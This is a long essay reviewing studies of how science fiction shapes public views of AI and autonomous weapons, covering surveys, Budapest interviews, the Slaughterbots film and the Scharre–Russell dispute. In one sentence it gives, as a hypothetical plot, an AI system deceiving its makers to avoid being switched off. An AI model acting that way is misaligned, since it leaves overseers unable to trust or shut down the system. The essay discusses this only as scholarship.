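Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Most opponents cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable for mistakes, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reports that people with military experience or military families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public, and that opposition was highest among troops on active duty. Soldiers have better sources of information about weapons than films. However, a national sample of 1,000 includes very few serving soldiers, so the figure for them is rough.

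People may also give a respectable reason for a fear that started somewhere else. Their answers also depend on how a survey presents the weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, and concluded that attitudes vary with the context a question provides. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. If she had described robots that turned on their masters, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. She thought researchers should ask a plain question and learn the context from people's explanations. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that they agreed about much of the substance and differed over survey methods.

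Each has a point. Horowitz's scenarios show that some opposition is conditional, but they cannot show how people feel about the weapons when nobody is arguing for them. A plain question avoids pushing people in either direction, but respondents still bring their own context to it, which for some will be a film.

Another way to test whether a fear is reasoned is to see whether it responds to relevant facts. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how prone to error people believed them to be, compared with systems that humans operate. This is what we would expect if people were weighing the risk of accidents, and their beliefs about error would probably matter less if they had a general dread of robots. But the finding doesn't show where their beliefs about accidents came from,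 and some may have come from films.

### Science fiction viewing and opinions of AI in general

The link with viewing looks different when people are asked about AI as a whole rather than autonomous weapons. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later.

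The survey asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers," and 11% named something from science fiction. *Terminator* or Skynet was the most common title, but only 35 people (less than 2% of the sample) mentioned it. Another 13% of answers described AI as dangerous or out of control, and only about 1% of respondents combined such a danger with science fiction. Since many people wrote only a word or two, these figures probably understate how many were thinking of films.

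Frequent viewers of science fiction were no more or less favourable to AI than people who seldom watched it. Viewing also did not predict how opinions changed between the two surveys. This is better evidence than a single survey provides, because Brewer and colleagues compared people who had started with similar opinions. But people chose how much science fiction to watch, and other differences between them could have affected how their opinions changed.

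The overall result combined two groups that differed. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science fiction viewers scored 2.89 on a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, and non-viewers scored 2.30. Among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues scored 1.77, and those who never did scored 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news coverage made the films' friendly machines more convincing and their murderous ones less so, while people talked more about the murderous ones because they are more fun to discuss. The survey did not record what anyone talked about, so this is a guess. These combined effects, together with a similar one for news and conversation, explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later opinions.

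The survey also treated all science fiction as one category, which includes Skynet but also Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*. A person who watches mostly *Star Trek* may come away hopeful. Young and Carpenter asked about particular hits, several of them about killer robots, and about weapons, which may be why they found a link between viewing and opposition. In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, however, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer.

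Pictures from the films can still affect support for AI when a text tells people how to interpret them. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by members of the same team, in which participants read either that AI would bring social progress or that it would get out of control. Some participants also saw images of either menacing machines such as Skynet or harmless helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who read the warning and saw the menacing images, and highest among people who read about progress and saw the helpers.

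### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys show how often people mention films but reveal little about how they use them. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, report interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. None studied a STEM subject or worked in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half gave their interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

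The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, whether or not they thought either was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected. Unlike the surveys, the interviews therefore distinguished what people could imagine from what they thought would happen.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Many used a film as shorthand, like the student who described a negative future as "Like the Matrix!" Some had picked up the plots from jokes and conversation. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up anyway.

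The gap between these 50 out of 60 and the 11% in the American survey comes mostly from the difference in method. Brewer and colleagues gave people one text box and asked for a first thought. Vicsek and Pinter talked to people for 30 to 60 minutes and asked them for the worst future they could imagine, which is close to asking for the plot of a film. Their figure shows that the students could recall these stories when asked, but not that they thought about AI in those terms from day to day.

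The students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped that AI would cure diseases and do dangerous jobs, but their accounts were short and abstract, and most often described an easier version of the present, with robots to wash the dishes. More than half said that the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama, which may also make it harder to describe at length, even if there were more films about it.

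### A kernel of truth, a century or two away

When the interviewers asked how realistic science fiction was, six students called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students typically answered that films contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it. One said the films all had "a little bit of truth in them" but were "terribly amplified."

In this answer, the students accepted the general worry, such as people losing control of machines they depend on, but rejected the particular events. Some explained the exaggeration by saying that a film needs conflict to attract an audience. They were correcting for the format, as Busselle and Bilandzic would expect, and a single survey question about realism would not have shown this.

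Most of the students also thought the darkest futures only partly feasible, and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. In the terms used for other films, they found the general danger plausible but very unlikely within their own lifetimes. The interview may have encouraged this by asking about visions 50 to 100 years ahead, but the students put the worst outcomes later still. Vicsek and Pinter point to psychological research showing that people are less motivated to act now on threats that seem distant. This perceived distance is a problem for anyone who uses fiction as a warning, and it helps explain why the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the people behind *Slaughterbots*, wanted to replace the Terminator image.

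A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. The Norwich audience for *The Day After Tomorrow*, whose expectation of climate change fell slightly, is a partial parallel, but researchers questioned those people before and after a screening. The Hungarian students were recalling years of viewing and explaining how they had formed their opinions, which people are not very good at. Some of them may have liked AI from the start and found the films annoying for that reason.

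### What using real AI changed

Many students in the first group of interviews had never used an advanced AI system. Several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. Films were often their main source of ideas about what AI might become. By the second group, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether computers make fair decisions. Students in the first group had often assumed that machines would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. Some in the second group worried that machines were already doing so.

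Some students thought using AI showed how much films exaggerate. Others found the films less far-fetched than before because chatbots could already talk so fluently.

The two groups were different people, interviewed about three years apart, so their own experience of AI is only one possible reason for the change. Newspapers also covered AI far more in 2024 than in 2021, and the students' friends and teachers were talking about it. Vicsek and Pinter give few counts for the comparison, so it's hard to say how large the change was. There is some other evidence that experience matters. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that experience of using a system such as ChatGPT was among the main factors associated with people's concerns about AI, along with gender and trust in science. As with films, though, people choose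 whether to use a chatbot, and those who fear AI may avoid it.

### Do people dismiss real risks that sound like a film?

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction. If this is right, the Terminator image harms campaigners by making the public too calm, an effect that Finn and McNeal did not consider.

Their interviews are consistent with the suggestion but do not test it, and Vicsek and Pinter present it only as an implication of what they found. The students discounted stories they knew to be fiction, which is sensible. The interviewers did not give them a documented risk that resembled a film and see whether they dismissed it. Some of the students' comments point the other way, since those who thought ChatGPT made the films less far-fetched took the films more seriously because of the resemblance.

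There is better evidence that people in positions of influence behave as though the effect exists. Humanitarian groups avoided the issue of autonomous weapons partly because they expected the public to laugh at it. Speakers in Geneva brought up *The Terminator* to make their opponents look hysterical. Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons* complains that people often use the Terminator scenario to dismiss important questions about human control of weapons. As a disarmament group, Project Ploughshares has an interest in the matter, but its complaint fits what Carpenter saw in Geneva. In 2010 the British researcher Jenny Kitzinger wrote an article about the "sci-fi alibi," her term for explaining away public concern about risk as a fear that came from films. These examples show that speakers use the comparison and expect it to work, but not that it changed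 any listener's mind.

Someone who mentions a film may have a serious point to make. Hughes and Kitzinger, in *Science fiction fears?*, analysed 20 focus groups and 45 interviews in Britain about the risks and benefits of science. According to a summary by SCARR, the research network that published the work, people often referred to fiction to raise concerns about the social and political setting of a technology, and less as a source of facts. A person who says that police drones are "like the Terminator" might mean that nobody will be held responsible for a mistaken killing, and an official who replies that the Terminator does not exist has not addressed that concern.

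It can also be hard to tell why somebody dismisses a risk. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* was released in 2019, a BBC article asked whether it could do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. It quoted Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, who called the prospect of machines with general intelligence "unrealistic." The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) repeated the exchange. Grefenstette's reason was that progress in AI still came from systems with very specific skills. That argument about the technology has aged badly, but it does not depend on the film. A reader who saw only the headline and the word "unrealistic" might think it did.

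Carpenter's wording experiment is the closest thing to a test. One reader of her 2013 post worried that the "killer robots" label made a serious subject sound like a comic book, and Carpenter replied that she had designed the experiment partly to find out whether it did. If the label trivialised the weapons, people who heard it should have opposed them less, and they didn't. But the label might have frightened some respondents and made others take the weapons less seriously, and these effects could have cancelled out in the average. The survey could not show this because each respondent heard only one version. A question of a few words is also very different from a real debate, in which an opponent may keep returning to the comparison.

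A proper test would start with a documented risk, such as a fault that sometimes lets a drone fire before its operator confirms the target. Every participant would read the same facts from the same expert. One group would read nothing else. A second would also read the expert's own comparison of the fault with *The Terminator*, and a third would read a defence official's remark that people worry about such faults because they have seen too many films. The researchers would assign people to the groups at random, as others have done with whole stories about AI. They would then ask how serious the fault is, how likely it is to kill somebody and whether the government should act. They would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the change in concern among the audience in Norwich. Asking the same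 questions before and after the reading would also show whether some people had become more worried while others became less worried.

Such an experiment would test only the resemblance that speakers point out. A warning can also resemble a film in its plot, as when an AI system deceives its makers to avoid being switched off. This is harder to test, because removing the resemblance means changing the events, which may also change how likely they are. Researchers would have to find pairs of risks that experts consider equally probable, where only one sounds like a film.

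Even when the Terminator image doesn't lead people to dismiss warnings about AI, it may do harm by drawing attention away from other risks. The students in Budapest could describe a robot uprising in detail but had less to say about biased software or lost jobs, especially before ChatGPT. Reynolds (2023) makes a similar point about war in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discussing uses of AI that some people consider mundane, such as processing data and supporting decisions. He mentions the technology company Palantir, which had recently claimed that its software was informing decisions about targets in Ukraine. Someone watching for an armed robot could easily overlook a program that lists targets for a human to approve.

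## Slaughterbots: a short film made for a weapons treaty

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, once discussed autonomous weapons with a very senior official at the US Department of Defense. The official said he had consulted his experts and there was no risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had been talking about a different risk. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that if this official did not understand what campaigners meant, probably nobody else did either, and that a video would make it clear.

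Russell worried about scale. If every weapon needs an operator, an attacker can use only as many as there are people to control them, but a few people could launch any number of weapons that choose their own targets. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had already warned about cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*.

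Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet people who could produce a film. They rewrote most of the outline, and the opening scene, in which a chief executive launches a product, was entirely the production company's idea. Matt Wood wrote the script and Stewart Sugg directed it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, paid for the film. FLI had already published open letters against autonomous weapons, so the film had a political purpose from the start.

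The makers considered 10 or 15 titles before choosing "Slaughterbots." They had been calling the weapons "drones," but American officials use that word for aircraft that a person flies remotely and disliked the confusion. Carpenter's survey had found that the label "killer robots" made little difference to opinion, but that may not be true of "slaughterbots."

### Geneva, November 2017

FLI released the film on the eve of the first formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which ran from 13 to 17 November 2017. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that governments have used to ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers in 1995. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the talks, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), Russell showed the film on the opening day at a briefing the campaign held alongside the official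 sessions.

Wareham credits the film with "a slew of media coverage" over the following two weeks. Teicher (2017), a participant in the conference, writes in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* that the film set the tone for the public debate, but that inside the conference, delegates from 86 countries were still arguing about what an autonomous weapon is and whether any already existed. Some governments suspected others of using the question of definition to avoid a serious debate.

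Three more countries called for a ban that week, bringing the total to 22. Brazil and Iraq did so on the day of the screening, but they had almost certainly prepared their statements for the opening debate in advance. Uganda followed on the last day, but neither report connects its decision with the film. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a politically binding agreement. The talks worked by consensus, and governments agreed only to meet for ten days the following year. *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), a news report, quotes the chair assuring critics of the slow progress that "Robots are not taking over the world," much the same assurance that the defence official had given Russell.

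### How the makers made it look real

*Slaughterbots* lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds. The chief executive of a company called StratoEnergetics stands on stage and shows the audience a drone that fits in his palm. It has a camera, face recognition software and a small explosive charge. After some tricks, it flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. He says that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that $25 million would buy enough drones to kill half a city. The film then cuts to news reports that unknown attackers have sent drones to kill politicians in Congress. Later, the attackers kill student activists they identified from social media. At the end, Russell speaks to the camera for about 40 seconds.

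Near-future fiction often has to explain a new technology without having a character lecture the audience. The film does this with its product launch. Viewers know such events from real companies, so they expect a salesman to explain what the product does and show it working. By the time the mannequin falls over, they know enough to follow the rest of the story.

The imitation news reports borrow a format that viewers associate with real events. They also let the writer leave out how somebody bought thousands of drones, hid them and got them to Washington, because a newsreader can report that nobody knows who was responsible. An ordinary thriller would have to show these steps, and viewers might notice if any of them seemed unlikely. The experts who later called the film unrealistic concentrated on these missing steps.

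The images fooled a professional, Crowder, who assumed that the production team had filmed a real remote-controlled drone. He was surprised to learn that all the drones were computer-generated, including the one in the chief executive's hand. The settings are real places. The team filmed armed police in Edinburgh on a Sunday morning because they needed empty streets in a city that viewers abroad would recognise.

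If Busselle and Bilandzic are right that viewers seldom notice realism but do notice lapses in it, the makers of Slaughterbots needed to avoid anything on screen that would make a viewer stop and object, and had little need to prove that the drones could exist. One critic made a similar point as a complaint, writing that the film's slick production helps to "gloss over its leaps of logic."

### From fiction to testimony

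When Russell appears, he tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation," because it shows the result of combining and shrinking existing technologies. He adds that letting machines choose to kill humans would be devastating to security and freedom.

Until Russell's closing speech, the film claims only that something like this could happen, as near-future fiction usually does. Its characters aren't accountable for what they say. When Crowder asked whether the film's chief executive was right that nothing could stop the drones, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" A screenwriter can always reply that a claim is just what the character would say, but an expert speaking under his own name can't. Russell gives the closing speech as himself, so other experts can check his claims and contradict him.

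Russell also vouches only for the components of the weapon. He does not say that governments will order it by the million or that terrorists will get hold of it, which are the events that make the film frightening. Viewers who hear a Berkeley professor say that the technology exists, right after watching a massacre, may think he is endorsing the whole story, though nobody seems to have tested this. A member of the Norwich audience for *The Day After Tomorrow* wanted to know where the truth ended and Hollywood started, and Russell answers that question only for the hardware.

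After Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, shared the film, commenters on Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry* argued about how to classify it. One said it wasn't fictional in the normal sense because its makers wanted to win support for a ban. Another replied, "Ah, so propaganda, then." These are only a few anonymous remarks, but they show how an explicit purpose can make a viewer more suspicious of a story.

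### Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, who had asked whether people would fear autonomous weapons without the *Terminator* films, became the best-known critic of *Slaughterbots*. He had helped write the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons and was then working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published six weeks after the film, he called it effective propaganda and "very much science fiction."

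Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but he objected to four assumptions about what would happen next: governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody would have an effective defence, governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to launch large, coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful." Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), another critical article, quotes the four assumptions in full.

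Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2018) replied a month later in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. Aguirre and Tegmark had helped found FLI and Conn worked for it, so all four had a direct interest in the film's reputation.

As evidence that such weapons could be mass-produced, they pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone that manufacturers were already making in quantity for use against people. The company that made its warhead described it as "fully scalable." In 2016 the US military had also released 103 Perdix micro-drones from three fighter jets, and the drones had flown as a swarm. They argued that an arms race would make such weapons smaller and cheaper, and that production would rise steeply once one person could launch thousands. But the Switchblade had a wingspan of 0.6 metres and needed a radio link to its operator, and the Perdix drones carried no weapons. The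 examples showed that the necessary technology was being developed, but not that any government wanted to use it for mass killing.

The argument about defences is harder to settle because the two sides had different targets in mind. Scharre wrote that the American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film shows larger drones blowing holes in walls for the others, but Scharre answered that defenders could build several layers. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could quickly develop cheap defences for a wide area. They cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in the Second World War. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, worse than at the start. Wire can protect a building whose owner expects an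 attack, but a whole city is much harder to cover. The Blitz shows that an urgent need for a defence doesn't guarantee one, though it is weak evidence about drones.

Scharre conceded that nothing could keep the basic technology from terrorists who wanted to turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he denied that they would get military-grade ones in huge numbers. Russell and colleagues replied that factory-made micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the terrorist group ISIS, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions if the black market had sold them. The arithmetic is reasonable, since $2 billion would buy two million drones at $1,000 each, but it assumes a black-market supply, which Scharre disputed.

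They replied to the objection about coordinated attacks that software does the coordinating. An armed group normally lacks the trained people for an operation on the scale of an army's, and autonomous weapons remove the need for them. This is Russell's original argument about scale, and it is the strongest part of the reply. However, somebody still has to buy the drones, move them and launch them without the police finding out.

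Each assumption combines a question about technology with one about how people and states would behave:

| Assumption | Question about technology | Question about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Governments mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction | Can factories make small, cheap drones that find and kill a person? | Would a government build them to kill civilians on a large scale? |
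| There is no effective defence | Can nets, guns or jammers stop a swarm? | Would governments pay to protect whole cities? |
| Terrorists obtain military-grade drones | How good a weapon can amateurs build from shop parts? | Would governments guard their stocks, and would companies check their customers? |
| Terrorists launch large, coordinated attacks | Can software replace trained operators? | Would a group choose this method and keep its plans secret? |

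An engineer can test what is in the middle column. Russell's speech at the end of the film is about that column, while most of Scharre's article is about the right column.

In April 2018 the Swiss government's drone and robotics centre carried out one such test. It set off a 3-gram shaped charge, an explosive that concentrates its force in one direction, against a model of a human head, and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. This confirmed the film's most shocking image, which critics had not challenged. Peter Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth who thought the film overblown, had already accepted that three grams of explosive to the head could kill. Höpflinger, who heads the Swiss centre, wrote that robotics often seems more mature than it is, though he expected cheap systems to become available to armed groups.

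Lee's own objection, in an article for The Conversation, was that selective killing on this scale would be far too expensive for terrorists and most armies, who had simpler methods. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who supported a ban, defended the film in the same article as "less a realistic portrayal" of how people would use the technology and more a wake-up call. He also expected small arms to remain the main weapons used in political violence for some time. The two academics disagreed less about how likely the film's scenario was than about whether an unlikely story could be a useful warning.

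### Would a treaty help?

The film ends with an appeal for a ban, so its critics also argued about whether one would help. Scharre wrote that a ban wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons and might not even cover the drones in the film, which are fairly discriminate, meaning they hit the chosen person and spare bystanders.

Russell accepted much of the point about terrorists. He told Crowder that small groups would find it increasingly easy to build a few such weapons, but that anyone with only a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand. Autonomy matters when an attacker has tens of thousands, and those have to come from factories. His model was the treaty on chemical weapons. The recipes are available online, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, partly because chemical companies have to check who is ordering large quantities. A similar treaty would aim to keep large stocks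 of drones off the market.

This turns the disagreement into questions that evidence might help answer, such as how well industry checks have worked for chemicals and whether drone parts, which have many more ordinary buyers, would be harder to control. The film and Russell's speech urge viewers to want a ban, but neither addresses these questions or explains how a ban would work.

### The weapons in 2025 and 2026

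Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce something like the film's drone in under two years. About three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued against the film on the grounds that no such weapon had appeared. The war in Ukraine has since provided much of the evidence that was missing in 2017.

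Small armed drones have become ordinary weapons. Swissinfo's *Swiss army continues field tests of minidrones* reports that their massive use has profoundly changed the fighting in Ukraine. Many still have human pilots, and the 20 recruits the Swiss army trained in 2025 learned to fly them through video goggles. The forum post *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* says that fist-sized aircraft are already at the front, as are semi-autonomous weapons that can track human targets, such as the Russian V2U. Its author shares Russell's fears but describes the arrival of miniature autonomous weapons as "looming" and does not claim that the complete weapon exists. In 2024, Bareis and Bächle considered fully autonomous weapons largely a conceptual possibility.

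The prediction of mass production has therefore partly come true. Governments make small lethal drones in enormous numbers, as Russell and colleagues expected, but use them mostly against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure. The Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine kill civilians, but they are large, simple machines that fly to a location and don't look for faces. Bareis and Bächle think crude drones like these are dangerous because they are so numerous and easy to get.

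The claim that no defence exists was wrong in 2017 and is still wrong, but defenders have found the problem harder than Scharre's remark about chicken wire suggests. Both armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads, much as he had in mind, but drones still get through. In August 2025 American paratroopers tested a drone that hunts other drones with a Claymore mine, which fires about 700 steel balls in a cone. The War Zone's *Claymore Mine Armed Drone Hunting Drone Tested By U.S. Army* reports that the operator seems to have set it off by hand after flying very close to the target. Crowder had suggested in 2017 that drones might fight drones, and Russell replied that defenders would have to station them almost everywhere. Switzerland has run trials to help close what armasuisse, its defence procurement agency, called a "capability gap" in protection against minidrones. World Radio Switzerland's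 *Switzerland needs drone manufacturers* reports that the agency's deputy director also warned that Europe was behind in this area. If armies have this much trouble protecting themselves, ordinary towns are not well protected.

The film's account of how terrorists would get the weapons now looks backwards. Its drones leak out of a military factory, whereas soldiers in Ukraine have attached grenades to civilian drones, and armed groups can do the same. Scharre was right that nobody could keep that technology out of terrorists' hands. People still disagree about whether terrorists could buy thousands of autonomous drones. In the comments on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, one reader expects terrorists to smuggle them like guns once a few armies have made them standard goods, and another asks why anyone would be able to buy killer drone swarms on Amazon.

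Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows that an armed group can organise a large, coordinated attack, which Scharre had doubted. But it relied mainly on gunmen and rockets. The closest match to the film's surprise attack was a state operation in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service hid more than 100 small drones in lorries and launched them at bombers on air bases deep inside Russia. That operation took many months to prepare. No small group has yet bought a swarm of drones and used it to carry out a massacre.

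The film's attackers choose their victims by sorting through personal data, and this part of the film has come closer to reality than either side of the dispute expected. Bareis and Bächle describe Israeli systems that reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and helped produce lists of people to kill in air strikes. Those strikes used conventional bombs, and people made the final decisions. Software that chooses targets can be just as dangerous with older weapons as with the tiny drones the film emphasizes.

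Scharre has become more worried about autonomy, or at least more public about it. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that armies were automating step by step the process of finding and attacking targets, much as carmakers approach self-driving. He said that keeping human control over warfare was "absolutely essential" and that nobody had good answers about how to end a war that machines fight at superhuman speed. This fear, that governments will lose control of their own forces, differs from the one in *Slaughterbots*.

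*Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) looks at science fiction more widely, comparing its military machines with existing ones. It finds that today's weapons pose serious military, legal and ethical risks but are too limited to be an existential threat by themselves. The danger could grow if armies connect many of them and give them more independence.

Diplomacy has moved much more slowly than the weapons. Russell told Crowder that the chance of a ban within ten years was less than even, and eight years later there was still no treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that led to further consultations in New York. But Russia voted against it, and the Geneva talks, which are due to report to a review conference in 2026, still work by consensus. In 2017 Russell had named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the Geneva talks.

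### The institute's later fiction

FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, just before another UN meeting. In it, all kinds of groups use autonomous weapons against civilians. Unlike the first film, it sets out a specific policy, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which FLI took from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The sequel also made a different claim about reality. Future of Life Institute's *If Human*, the film's web page, says that the first film warned of what was coming and that the sequel shows the weapons "have arrived." The institute's press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), notes that critics had called the first film unrealistic but says armies had since used slaughterbots on the battlefield. The release doesn't identify the weapons, but it probably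 refers to drones in Libya, which a UN panel had described that year as able to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that they had killed anyone in that way. Even if they had, this would show that a weapon could choose its own target but do little to answer Scharre's other objections.

*Artificial Escalation* (2023) takes the same approach to nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the film is set in 2032, when the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear weapons control systems to give commanders better information and more time. Instead, events move faster, and officers have only moments to understand a crisis before it becomes a catastrophe.

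The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a written backstory with its film *Artificial Escalation*, giving notes and references for each event in the timeline to make the story "both plausible and illustrative." Readers can check these events in a way that viewers of *Slaughterbots* could not. The backstory resembles a scenario forecast, although FLI calls it fiction and does not claim that the events are likely. References can show that each step has some basis in real trends, but not that the whole chain is probable.

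The film-maker Suzy Shepherd, who mostly edits factual videos, made *Writing Doom* (2024) and entered it in a Future of Life Institute (FLI) competition for works that explain the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It won the $20,000 grand prize from more than 180 entries. In Shepherd's summary for FLI, a team of television writers has to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, with help from a newcomer.

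The writers have to make the villain believable, so they can voice a sceptical viewer's doubts and argue about them. Absorbed audiences tend to argue back less, but Shepherd makes the arguing part of the plot. This also avoids the problem with Russell's closing speech, because the characters discuss which parts of their story make sense, and nobody has to step out of the fiction to vouch for it. It works less well as evidence, since Shepherd wrote both the doubts and the answers.

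### Views and beliefs

Crowder wrote on 5 December 2017 that *Slaughterbots* had drawn hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube. Scharre put the figure at over 2 million by 22 December. FLI claimed more than 70 million in a 2021 press release but did not say how it had counted them or on which platforms. The numbers may not be comparable, but the film clearly reached far more people than an arms control report would.

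A view count shows only that a video started playing, not whether people finished it, thought the drones were possible or likely, or already opposed such weapons. *The Day After* reached a huge audience, yet surveys found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. Researchers don't seem to have run similar surveys about *Slaughterbots*. News coverage and the film's awards at Cannes are evidence of attention and craftsmanship, but they don't show what viewers believed.

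In *Seat at the Table*, a forum post about her next film, Shepherd asked people to show the film to friends who knew little about AI and report their reactions, because she found it hard to gauge a film's effect. She had also decided to change her tone, because she thought stories about AI, including her own, tended to be so gloomy that they discouraged people from acting.

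## Documentary and dramatised fact: Immoral Code, The AI Doc and Artificial

Nobody can film an event that hasn't happened yet, so the makers of *Slaughterbots* invented one and had Russell vouch for the technology afterwards. Film-makers who want to use real people and events have to find something in the present or past that stands in for the danger, and they usually need staging or expert prediction to connect the two.

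### Immoral Code: filming people who can't decide

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Carpenter studied, commissioned *Immoral Code* (2022) from the director Matthew Harmer and the London creative agency Nice and Serious. According to a review on the short-film website Short of the Week, the 23-minute film begins with experts explaining the issue. Ordinary people, some with a friend or relative, then sit in front of a plain computer screen and think aloud as they answer questions that get morally harder. The format roughly imitates an algorithm working through a series of decisions.

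Their hesitation is real and shows that people find it hard to say when killing is acceptable. The film-makers supplied the link to weapons, wrote the questions and had the screen display them slowly. The reviewer noticed that the camera angles and editing suggest something menacing behind the screen, a technique familiar since HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reviewer explains that the story had no villain because an algorithm isn't a character. In 2013 the same campaign told journalists that it was not talking about the Terminator.

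The case for a ban rests on people's hesitation. The reviewer asks how anyone could write values into code if people struggle even to recognise the values behind their own answers. But a supporter of the weapons could reply that soldiers also find these decisions hard and sometimes get them wrong. Filming people's doubts can't show whether a machine would do better or worse, and the survey experiment *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that people's beliefs about this mattered a good deal to their attitudes.

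Viewers also have to trust the editors. The Moral Machine experiment put similar dilemmas on a screen, but its researchers could count how many people gave each answer. An audience watching *Immoral Code* can't tell how many participants answered quickly and easily, because the editors may have cut those answers in favour of hesitation, which makes better footage.

Short of the Week called the sessions "simply ingenious" and thought they would lead viewers to answer the questions themselves instead of sitting through a lecture. If so, the film prompts objections that viewers absorbed in a story tend not to raise. The website disclosed that one of the people who developed the film's idea also works for the site. Researchers don't seem to have surveyed the film's audience.

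### The AI Doc: forty experts and an expectant father

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* relies mainly on expert prediction. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell while expecting his first child, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Sundance's article on the January 2026 premiere, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that the team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and that Roher interviewed more than 40 for the film.

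*Movie Review*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, summarises *The AI Doc*. The film begins with researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone. Roher is frightened and looks for hope, which he gets from optimists who argue that technology has always made life better. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender appear next, in a part about deepfakes, inequality and concentrated power. Roher then talks to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The film ends by urging viewers to contact their representatives and seek an international treaty.

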